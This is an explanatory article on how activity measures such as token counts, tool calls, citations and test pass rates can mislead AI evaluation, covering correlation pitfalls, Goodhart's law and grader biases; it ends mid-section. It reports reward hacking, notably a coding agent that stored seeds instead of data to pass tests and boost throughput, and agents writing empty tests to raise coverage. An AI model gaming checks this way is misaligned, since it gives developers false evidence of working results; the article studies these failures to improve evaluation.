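# Activity measures mistaken for capability in AI evaluation

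## What an activity proxy is and how it can mislead

Developers of AI systems, and the companies that buy them, want to know whether a system can do a given piece of work. *Task success* means that whoever set the task got what they needed, and the direct way to assess it is to have a competent person judge the result. This takes time, so evaluators often count something instead, such as how much text the system wrote, how many tools it used or how many tests its code passed. An *activity proxy* is a count of what a system visibly does, used in place of a judgment of whether it succeeded. Some activity proxies match success closely. Others overstate it, are unrelated to it, or are higher for systems that do worse work.

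Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, describes a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. The agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed its tests, but the database had stopped storing data. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells the story from a conference talk. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote, gives the first-hand account.

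The group had built a pipeline of agents to write key-value stores from scratch. A key-value store is one of the simplest kinds of database. A program saves a value under a label, called the key, and later uses the key to retrieve it. In each round the agents proposed a design, wrote the code, ran correctness checks and measured throughput, the number of operations completed per second. After about twelve rounds without progress, throughput jumped roughly sixfold. A reviewer who found the gain surprising read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers read requests. The benchmark that supplied the test data computes each value from the key and a small seed number by a fixed rule. The agent had identified this rule and written a database that stored a 16-byte seed for each key instead of the value, then recomputed the value whenever the benchmark requested it. The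 database returned the right bytes, so it passed the checks. It was faster because it stored so little data that the whole workload fitted in memory.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to two separate gaps. The first, which they call a requirement gap, is that nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever a client gives it. They add that few people would think to state this, and that they hadn't either. The second, which they call a model gap, is that the benchmark used predictable values, while real users' data can be anything. "Model" here means the picture of the outside world that a test assumes. Fixing one gap would have left the other open.

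The evaluators in this case had two measures, a test result and throughput. The test result could not separate the version that discarded the data from versions that kept it, since both passed. Throughput did separate them, but it was highest for the version that failed as a database, because that version discarded the data. Throughput was still a reasonable thing to measure. Once Liu and colleagues had added an auditing agent that looks for such tricks and writes new tests against them, the pipeline's stores had higher throughput than the best existing one on all 18 specifications they tried.

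Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns a high score without doing what the task's author wanted. It requires no intent to deceive. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects, so it tips dirt onto the floor and sweeps it up again.

### The parts of an evaluation

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word. Many models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and this *written reasoning* uses tokens like any other text.

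An *agent* is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. The model writes a request, an outside program carries it out, the result goes back into the text the model reads, and the model writes its next request. Each request, such as a web search or a shell command, is a *tool call*. A *run* is one attempt by one system at one task, and its *log* is the full record of that attempt. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a log a "transcript".

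A *grader* is the person, language model, or ordinary software that assigns the score. For code, the grader is usually a *test suite*, a set of small programs that run the code and check whether it does what it should. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), the agent receives a body of code and a description of a fault, and writes a repair. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the repaired code must then pass two sets of tests, those that exposed the fault and those that the code passed before the repair.

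Another kind of grader, the state check, inspects the environment the agent acted on. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the log may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Evaluators check whether any of these graders is reliable by comparing it with a *reference judgment*, a careful expert verdict on task success.

### From effort to outcome

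Some activity proxies are much further from success than others. In a 2023 article on measuring programmers' productivity, the software engineers Beck and Orosz describe work as a chain of effort, output, outcome and impact. Planning and coding are effort, and the finished feature, its code and its design documents are output. An outcome might be that customers get stuck less often while signing up, and the impact is the revenue that follows. Beck and Orosz argue that measuring earlier in the chain is easier but more likely to have unintended consequences, because people start working to improve the number. They were writing about human programmers, but the chain applies reasonably well to agents.

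The measures at the effort end are the number of tokens, steps and tool calls, and the hours an agent works unattended. None of these would change if someone deleted the agent's finished work at the last moment. In a database project by Liu and colleagues, the agent stopped looking for better designs at round 22 of a 50-round run. It wrote that every substantial change had made things slower, failed a check or timed out, so it should keep the current version. The remaining rounds still ran, so anyone counting them would have seen steady work to the end. A later run with a better prompt found a faster design.

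Answer length, number of citations and lines of code are measured further along, at the output stage, and show only how much was produced. The number of citations is the same whether or not the cited pages support the sentences they follow. Beck writes elsewhere that measuring lines of code "is just too early in the chain of delivering value."

The share of tests passed is a much closer measure of success than any of these, because a test runs the product and checks its behaviour. Useless output still adds to a token count, but useless code will usually fail a decent test. Even so, test results can mislead. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use the term *outcome validity* for the condition that a positive result indicates task success, and they point out that tests can miss important edge cases. The evaluation organisation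 METR (2026) found that project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified repairs it studied. Krentsel and colleagues argue that even a formal proof does not fully establish success, because it shows only that the code meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

Activity counts do have uses. Token counts, for example, directly measure how much text a run consumed, so they are a good guide to its cost. In its sample set-ups, Anthropic lists turns, tool calls and tokens as figures to track, under a separate heading from the graders. These figures mislead when someone treats them as a sign of how well the run went. Checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order is a milder form of the same mistake. Anthropic found that this produced brittle tests, because agents regularly reach a valid result in ways the test's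 designer did not foresee. Its advice is often to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took."

### Four relations between a proxy and success

A proxy can relate to task success in four ways. A *sound* proxy agrees with the reference judgment on both the ranking of systems and their level of success. An *inflated* proxy overstates success but still ranks systems in the right order. A high score on an *uninformative* proxy is no more likely to belong to a good system than to a bad one. An *anticorrelated* proxy is higher when task success is lower.

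The usual summary of such a relation is the correlation coefficient, written r. For pairs of a proxy score x and a success score y, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Each product in the numerator is positive when a system is above average on both scores or below average on both, and negative when it is above average on one and below on the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and +1. A value near +1 means the two scores rise together along a straight line, 0 means no linear relation, and a value near −1 means one falls as the other rises.

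The scores below are invented. One column shows how many of 100 tasks each of four agents completed, as checked by experts. The other columns show the agents' scores on four proxies, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Agent | Tasks really completed | Sound proxy | Inflated proxy | Uninformative proxy | Anticorrelated proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 79 | 95 | 65 | 35 |
| B | 60 | 62 | 88 | 55 | 50 |
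| C | 40 | 39 | 74 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 20 | 21 | 65 | 60 | 90 |
| r with tasks completed | | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | −0.97 |

A buyer who uses the sound proxy picks agent A and knows roughly what to expect. A buyer who uses the inflated proxy also picks A, but expects 95 tasks and gets 80. The inflated proxy also understates the differences between agents, since A and D are actually 60 tasks apart but only 30 points apart on the proxy. The correlation of 0.99 does not reveal these errors, because r is unaffected by a shift in level or a change of scale. Telling an inflated proxy from a sound one requires comparing the proxy's actual numbers with expert verdicts.

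If the buyer uses the uninformative proxy, they pick C by chance. The anticorrelated proxy leads them to pick D, the worst of the four, so they would do better on average by choosing at random.

Evaluators can still use an inflated proxy for ranking, and they can correct its level by having experts check a sample of runs to estimate how much to subtract. In the table, that amount would have to vary from 15 points for A to 45 for D. Subtracting points does not fix an anticorrelated proxy, and collecting more of the same data only makes the wrong choice look better supported. Evaluators have to drop the proxy or show that the negative correlation is stable enough to treat lower scores as a sign of greater capability.

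Whether a count correlates positively or negatively with success depends on what is being compared. A count may rise with success across different systems but fall with it across repeated runs of one task, for instance because hard tasks and failing attempts both require extra steps. An anticorrelated proxy is therefore one that falls as success rises in the particular comparison it is used for. In the database case, throughput gave the wrong ranking of one version against its predecessors, which tells us little about how throughput behaves across databases in general.

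### Why evaluators use proxies anyway

Anthropic notes that once a team has a fixed set of tasks, it can track token use, latency, cost and error rates with no further work. The team also does not need to decide in advance what to count. In the auditing system that *A^2E* (2026) presents, a database records each run's turns, tool calls, errors and resource use, so evaluators can compute a new metric without running the agent again.

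Expert review takes minutes per run at best. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. They took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose the better of two answers and 4.73 minutes to score one answer against a list of criteria. About 3,000 of these judgments took the lawyers 242 hours, which the researchers value at $48,500. Larger pieces of work take longer to judge. In *HERA* (2026), a study of an agent that runs measurements on quantum devices, an expert needed about 8 to 12 hours over two days to grade the agent's claims one by one.

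In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, each expert comparison took over an hour on average. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites GDPval's figures that an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an answer, while the model GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Judging the draft therefore takes about 24 times as long as producing it, and a faster model increases that ratio.

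Many teams use a language model as the grader, which at least reads the work. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) tested a chat agent on 108 scenarios in 12 minutes for $0.17, with one model playing the customer and another judging the conversation. A human evaluator would have taken 27 hours and cost $540. But a model's verdicts must be checked against experts' before they can be relied on, and the experts are an imperfect standard too. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the grader as a proxy but still recommend the human comparison.

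## How a measure that tracks success can point the wrong way

A proxy that rises with expert verdicts in one comparison can still be negatively correlated with success in the next. Some of the causes are arithmetical and turn up in any collection of logs, while others appear only once someone tries to raise the proxy.

### Pooling runs from different models

Take two models that each attempt the same set of tasks many times. The figures are invented.

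| Model | Runs | Tokens per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Short | 10,000 | 35% |
| Weak | Long | 20,000 | 25% |
| Strong | Short | 40,000 | 75% |
| Strong | Long | 80,000 | 65% |

The four rows average 37,500 tokens and 50% success. With tokens in thousands and success in percentage points, the formula for r gives 1,550 / √(2,875 × 1,700), or about +0.70. Each model's success rate is 10 percentage points lower on long runs than on short ones, but an analyst who saw only r would conclude that longer runs go with success.

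Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*: an association in a whole population reverses inside the groups that make it up. It happens because covariance, the average product of the two deviations, has two parts:

Cov(x, y) = average covariance within models + covariance of the models' averages

In the example, the total is +387.5, the sum of −62.5 within models and +450 between them. The strong model uses more tokens and succeeds more often, and this difference between models outweighs the negative relation between token use and success within each model.

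The figure of +0.70 comes from group averages, which smooth out the chance variation in single runs. If each row has the same number of runs and each run is scored as a pass or a fail, the pooled correlation is only +0.29 and the correlation within each model is −0.11, so the signs are still opposite.

Both signs are correct, but each applies to a different decision. A buyer choosing between these two models with only their token counts to go on should pick the one that uses more. A developer deciding which of the strong model's runs to trust should prefer the short ones. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (2013) that the paradox is most likely when people carry a conclusion from one level to another, such as from populations to individuals.

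The same reversal occurs with real AI metrics. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether the similarity between a model's internal representations of two languages predicts how well a skill transfers from one to the other. For recognising names in text, the correlation was −0.18 over all 396 combinations of model and language pair, but it was positive within each of the three models (+0.37, +0.51 and +0.60). The pooled correlation was negative because the model with the highest average similarity happened to have the lowest average score.

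Pooling data across groups can also create a correlation or hide one. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), a study of African-language text, reports one candidate predictor whose correlation with the outcome fell from +0.296 in the pooled data to +0.061 after controlling for language. Another predictor's correlation went from −0.009 to −0.127. Anyone choosing between them by pooled correlation would have kept the first, although the second was more strongly correlated with the outcome once language was controlled for.

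### Difficulty as a common cause

Reversals also occur with a single model, because its tasks differ in difficulty. Hard tasks take more steps, and the model fails them more often. Let D be a task's difficulty, L the length of a run and S its success on a continuous scale:

L = aD + u

S = −bD + cL + v

Here a and b are positive, u and v are independent chance variation, and c is the true effect of extra length on success. The covariance of length and success across all runs is

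Cov(L, S) = c·Var(L) − ab·Var(D)

This covariance can be negative even when c is positive. If a and b are 1, c is 0.3, and D, u and v each have a variance of 1, then length has a variance of 2, the covariance is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the correlation is about −0.23. Across repeated runs of the same task, difficulty doesn't vary, and the correlation is +0.29. In this model, extra tokens help on every task, but longer runs in the log still tend to fail more often.

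Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, treat this as Simpson's paradox with a continuous third variable instead of separate groups. Controlling for that variable can shrink, enlarge or reverse an association.

Evaluators need to separate the *between-task correlation* of run length with success, measured across different tasks, from the *within-task correlation*, measured across repeated runs of one task. Even the within-task correlation doesn't isolate the effect of length, because an early mistake can cause both a long run and a failure. An agent that misreads a file in its third step may take another fifty steps dealing with the consequences and then fail, and stopping the run sooner would not have made it succeed.

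### Keeping only the high scorers

Evaluators rarely study every system. They look at the finalists, the top of a leaderboard or the runs that passed a filter, and this selection changes how a measure correlates with success.

Suppose 1,000 agents have true skill spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each agent's score equals its skill, except that 50 agents, chosen at random, have a loophole worth 100 extra points. Across all 1,000 agents, score and skill correlate at +0.80, so score looks like a good proxy for skill. If an evaluator keeps only the agents that score 80 or more, 190 ordinary agents remain, with an average skill of 90, along with all 50 loophole agents, whose skill averages 50 but whose scores average 150. Among these 240 agents, score and skill correlate at −0.32. If the evaluator raises the cutoff to just above 100, only loophole agents remain, and average skill drops from 82 to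 50, the same as picking agents at random.

How badly a measure misleads depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. When the error follows a normal distribution, selecting on M does little damage. But when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this "strong" case as one where raising the cut-off further reduces the average G of the remaining candidates.

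Selection can also create a negative correlation between unrelated measures. Suppose a proxy and skill are unrelated and both normally distributed, and a buyer shortlists the agents for which the two add up to more than average. Within the shortlist they correlate at −0.47, because an agent with a poor score on one got in only if it scored well on the other. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. An evaluator who finds a negative correlation among finalists should therefore check the rejected systems before drawing conclusions, since the proxy may be useless but harmless.

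### Why correlations do not chain together

Teams often validate a proxy at one remove. They find that tool calls correlate with tests passed, they know that tests passed correlate with expert approval, and they infer that tool calls correlate with expert approval. The inference fails unless both correlations are strong. For any three quantities A, B and C,

r_AB·r_BC − √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)] ≤ r_AC ≤ r_AB·r_BC + √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)]

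If both known correlations are 0.6, the third lies anywhere in 0.36 ± 0.64, from −0.28 to +1.

*Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (Cook, 2019) explains the bound geometrically. If two variables are drawn as arrows, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them, so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. If A and C are each 53 degrees from B, on opposite sides, then they are about 106 degrees apart and their correlation is −0.28.

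A simple example reaches this lower limit. Let B and E be independent, each with variance 1, and let A = 0.6B + 0.8E and C = 0.6B − 0.8E. A could be the number of tool calls, B the test score, C an expert's willingness to approve the result, and E the amount of code that no test exercises. Writing more of this code raises A, leaves B unchanged, and lowers C.

R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* explains that the correlations between A and B and between B and C determine the sign of the correlation between A and C only when r_AB² + r_BC² is greater than 1. If the first two correlations are positive and equal, each must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that the third is positive. At 0.6, the squares add up to only 0.72, so the third can be negative.

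Knowing the causes can settle cases that the bound leaves open. The LessWrong discussion *when is correlation transitive* points out that correlation often carries from A through B to C when B lies on the causal path from A to C or is a common cause of both, but not when A and C separately cause B. For instance, persistence and talent might each raise an agent's pass rate while being unrelated to each other.

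The best-known real case comes from medicine, where clinical trials often use a *surrogate*, a quick measurement that stands in for a slow outcome such as survival. In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between surrogate and outcome does not in general guarantee that treatment moves both in the same direction.

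Heart-attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. The researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch.

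*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a treatment can improve a surrogate and still reduce survival. The treatment may affect survival directly as well as through the surrogate. In a linear model, its total effect is ab + d, where a is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, b is the surrogate's effect on survival, and d is the treatment's direct effect on survival. Even if a and b are both positive, the total is negative when d is negative and larger in magnitude than ab. In agent evaluation, the "treatment" is a change to the prompt, the tools or the training. A prompt that demands more checking might raise the share of tests passed, but it might also have the direct effect of filling the code with special cases that make it hard to maintain.

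Reversals like this may be uncommon in practice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most said that a product change's short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months.

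The exceptions were concentrated in a few areas, including content quality. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results worse, users put more effort into refining their queries to complete the same task, then gradually came back less often. At Facebook, a group of users whose feed had fewer quality filters was more active after one month but less active after two years.

These figures probably understate the risk for token counts and tool calls. The platforms mostly compared early and later readings of the same metric, whereas an activity proxy and an expert verdict are different quantities.

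### Paying only for the part that can be measured

So far the systems have not responded to being measured. When they do, effort can move towards the measured part of the work and away from the rest. The standard treatment comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist.

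In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, in amounts t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂). Only the first task is measurable, and only with some error, so the employer observes x = t₁ + ε and pays a wage of αx + β. The number α is the bonus per unit of measured work. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise αt₁ − C. The employer chooses α to maximise B − C − ½rα²σ², where σ² is the variance of the error and r is the worker's dislike of risk. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is

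α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ measures how much more tiring one task becomes with effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes tiring in itself.

The numerator is the net value of an extra unit of effort on the measured task. That unit is worth B₁, but it displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on the unmeasured task, each worth B₂. If the loss exceeds the gain, the best bonus is negative, even though the measured task is useful and even if the employer can measure it perfectly. When C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, so rewarding the measured task helps both.

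In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. If practising for the test takes time from teaching pupils to think and write, pupils can score higher while getting a worse education. If practising makes the other teaching easier, the scheme is sound. We can't tell from the formula which is true of a given school or benchmark.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result concerns a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure speed but not care, and a job done without care is worthless. Suppose the builder will give 10 units of attention without a bonus, and the value of the job is √(care × speed). On a fixed wage, the owner can ask for 5 units of each, and the value is 5. With a bonus for speed, the builder might work harder, giving 12 units to speed and none to care. Measured output then more than doubles, but the value falls to zero. They prove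 that in such a case the best linear contract has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI, with the system's designer as the employer and the AI system as the worker. The shift of effort applies well to AI, since a model rewarded only for passing tests has no incentive to work on anything the tests miss. The remedy of a fixed wage is harder to apply because it assumes that people will work up to some limit without a bonus. Removing an AI system's reward leaves only whatever its earlier training provided.

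### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. The better-known wording of *Goodhart's law* came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains the logic behind the law. A positive correlation between a proxy and a goal in existing data doesn't prove that the action expected to score highest on the proxy is also the one expected to best achieve the goal. The paper also cautions that optimisation doesn't make every proxy harmful.

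In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four variants, which differ in whether they can reverse the sign.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. If a proxy equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, the expected quality of something that scores x̂ is

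E[X | x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

The fraction at the end is the squared correlation between proxy and quality. With a correlation of 0.6, only 36% of any lead in score reflects quality. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies this to picking the top scorer among N candidates. The top scorer of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, of which about 1.2 is quality and the rest luck. Expected quality still rises with the score, however strong the selection. In the terms used earlier for the four agents, regressional Goodhart by itself inflates the proxy but never makes it anticorrelated with quality.

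*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a range where the earlier relation between the measure and success no longer holds, and can even reverse. Among answers of 50 to 300 words, longer ones may be better because the short ones leave things out, but answers of 3,000 words may be worse. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise test coverage, the share of code that tests run, and writes trivial tests that run every line but check nothing.

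In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. For example, well-informed answers may be both longer and better, in which case length predicts quality. Padding an answer adds no information, so it leaves quality unchanged, or lowers it if the padding makes the answer harder to read.

In *adversarial Goodhart*, something works against the measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, define it as the system under training actively manipulating the proxy. They thought the models of the time were too weak to do this, but expected that to change. The database that recomputed the benchmark's values instead of storing them comes close to this variant.

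### Over-optimisation curves

*Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where task success stops rising and starts to fall. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this effect using *reward models*, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to grade another model's answers automatically during training.

Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

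They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In *reinforcement learning*, training adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure how far optimisation had moved the model's output from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new outputs. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R, measured from its starting level, followed

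best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β, both positive, depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). It returns to its starting level at twice that distance and is lower beyond it. For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the gold score peaks at β·e^(α/β − 1) when d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain disappears at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

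With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The decline after that is gentle with this method, and the gold score is still 1.16 when choosing among 60,000 answers. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. It is inflated before the peak and anticorrelated with success after it, although the grader hasn't changed.

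Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions remained accurate up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, so they peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Because regressional Goodhart cannot produce a decline under the assumptions above, the researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart.

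The experiment dates from the GPT-3 era. Its gold standard was a model, so the experiment does not measure any gap between what human graders prefer and what they need.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In the study, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have worsened it, so length was not the only weakness.

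Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, σ is the spread in answer quality, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks a decline. Extra data raises it very slowly: doubling the ceiling means raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, curves of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

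*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also concludes that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how capable the optimiser is. In the paper's model, a sufficiently capable optimiser ends up worse off than if it had ignored the proxy, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true goal. With suitably limited capability, even a proxy with little information can improve on the starting point. A proxy that was safe for training a weak model may therefore be unsafe for a stronger one.

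### Which mechanisms need someone to optimise the proxy

Pooling, task difficulty and a weak chain of correlations can each reverse the sign of the correlation between a proxy and success, even in logs that nobody has tried to influence. An evaluator can look for these problems in existing data by splitting it by model and by task, and by comparing the proxy directly with expert verdicts. Selection can cause a reversal only when someone chooses by score, but the systems themselves don't have to change. The surrogate paradox requires an intervention, but the intervention doesn't have to target the surrogate.

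The multitask effect and the extremal, causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law cause problems when someone rewards or pursues the proxy. Data collected before then may not show these problems, because nobody had yet written the padded answers or the empty tests. Optimization pressure can also come from outside formal training. For example, a team that tries forty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score is running best-of-n with n = 40.

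## Experiments on graders: longer, better formatted and better cited answers

A grader can respond to an answer's content, but also to easily counted features such as its length, headings, bullet points and citations. *Verbosity bias* is a grader's tendency to prefer the longer of two answers regardless of their content.

Researchers study such biases in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they change an answer's appearance but not its content, so any change in the grade is due to appearance. In a statistical adjustment, they use verdicts on ordinary answers to estimate how much of each system's score is associated with length or formatting. An adjustment needs no new answers, but longer answers may also be better, and the estimate can't separate this from a grader's preference for length. Both methods examine only the grade, so finding out which answer served the person who asked still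 requires a reference judgment.

### Human voters and style control

Much of the evidence on human voters comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that later became LMArena and is now simply Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β such that

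P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), written by the site's developers, introduced *style control*, which adds the style of the two answers to this formula. In place of β_A − β_B it uses

β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z's are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The γ's measure how strongly each feature is associated with winning. The regression estimates them together with the models' strengths, and the adjusted leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

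Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the three Markdown features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. If each feature is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of beating an equally strong model's answer. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the Markdown coefficients rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, presumably because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long.

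A modest effect on each vote was enough to rearrange the ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The two versions of the leaderboard therefore put GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus in opposite orders, although the same model came first in both.

The adjusted version may still be wrong. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality. Writing out the reasoning for a maths problem, for example, may make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then attribute part of that improvement to length instead of to the model.

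LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added adjustments for the number of emoji and the emotional tone of the answer, with the same caveat that a positive tone may accompany better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard of human votes that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site also began correcting some of its votes for bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

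For *Style Over Substance* (2025), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had crowd workers and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When graders scored accuracy separately from the other qualities, the language models' evaluations improved significantly, but the crowd workers' showed no significant change.

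### Votes for answers with more citations

Citations ought to be a better sign of quality than length, because readers can use them to check claims. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, tested whether voters reward citations that support the claims they are attached to. They collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from 13 models that could search the web, and added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model, as style control does.

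Voters preferred longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). The researchers then used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims, open the page cited for each claim and label the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

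Voters who notice citations but don't open them would produce this pattern. An irrelevant link was nearly as strongly associated with winning votes as a good one, so citation count is an uninformative proxy for whether an answer is well supported, at least in these votes. But the "irrelevant" label covers a range of faults. Sometimes the model had invented a connection, and sometimes it had cited a related page or drawn an inference that went slightly beyond the source. A voter might reasonably value some of those links. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, so it does not establish that adding a useless link to a given answer would win votes.

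Voters' choices also depended on more than length and the number of citations. The length coefficient fell to 0.156 on requests for a single fact, where a long answer is mostly a hindrance. Models that reason before answering cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, but they generally won more votes. Citing Wikipedia was associated with losing, perhaps because its articles are broad and often out of date for news questions.

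To check the votes, three experts judged 100 of the pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control to its search leaderboard by default, after noticing that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Language models took over much of this grading. AlpacaEval, an early benchmark of this kind, has 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one. A grader, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's *win rate*.

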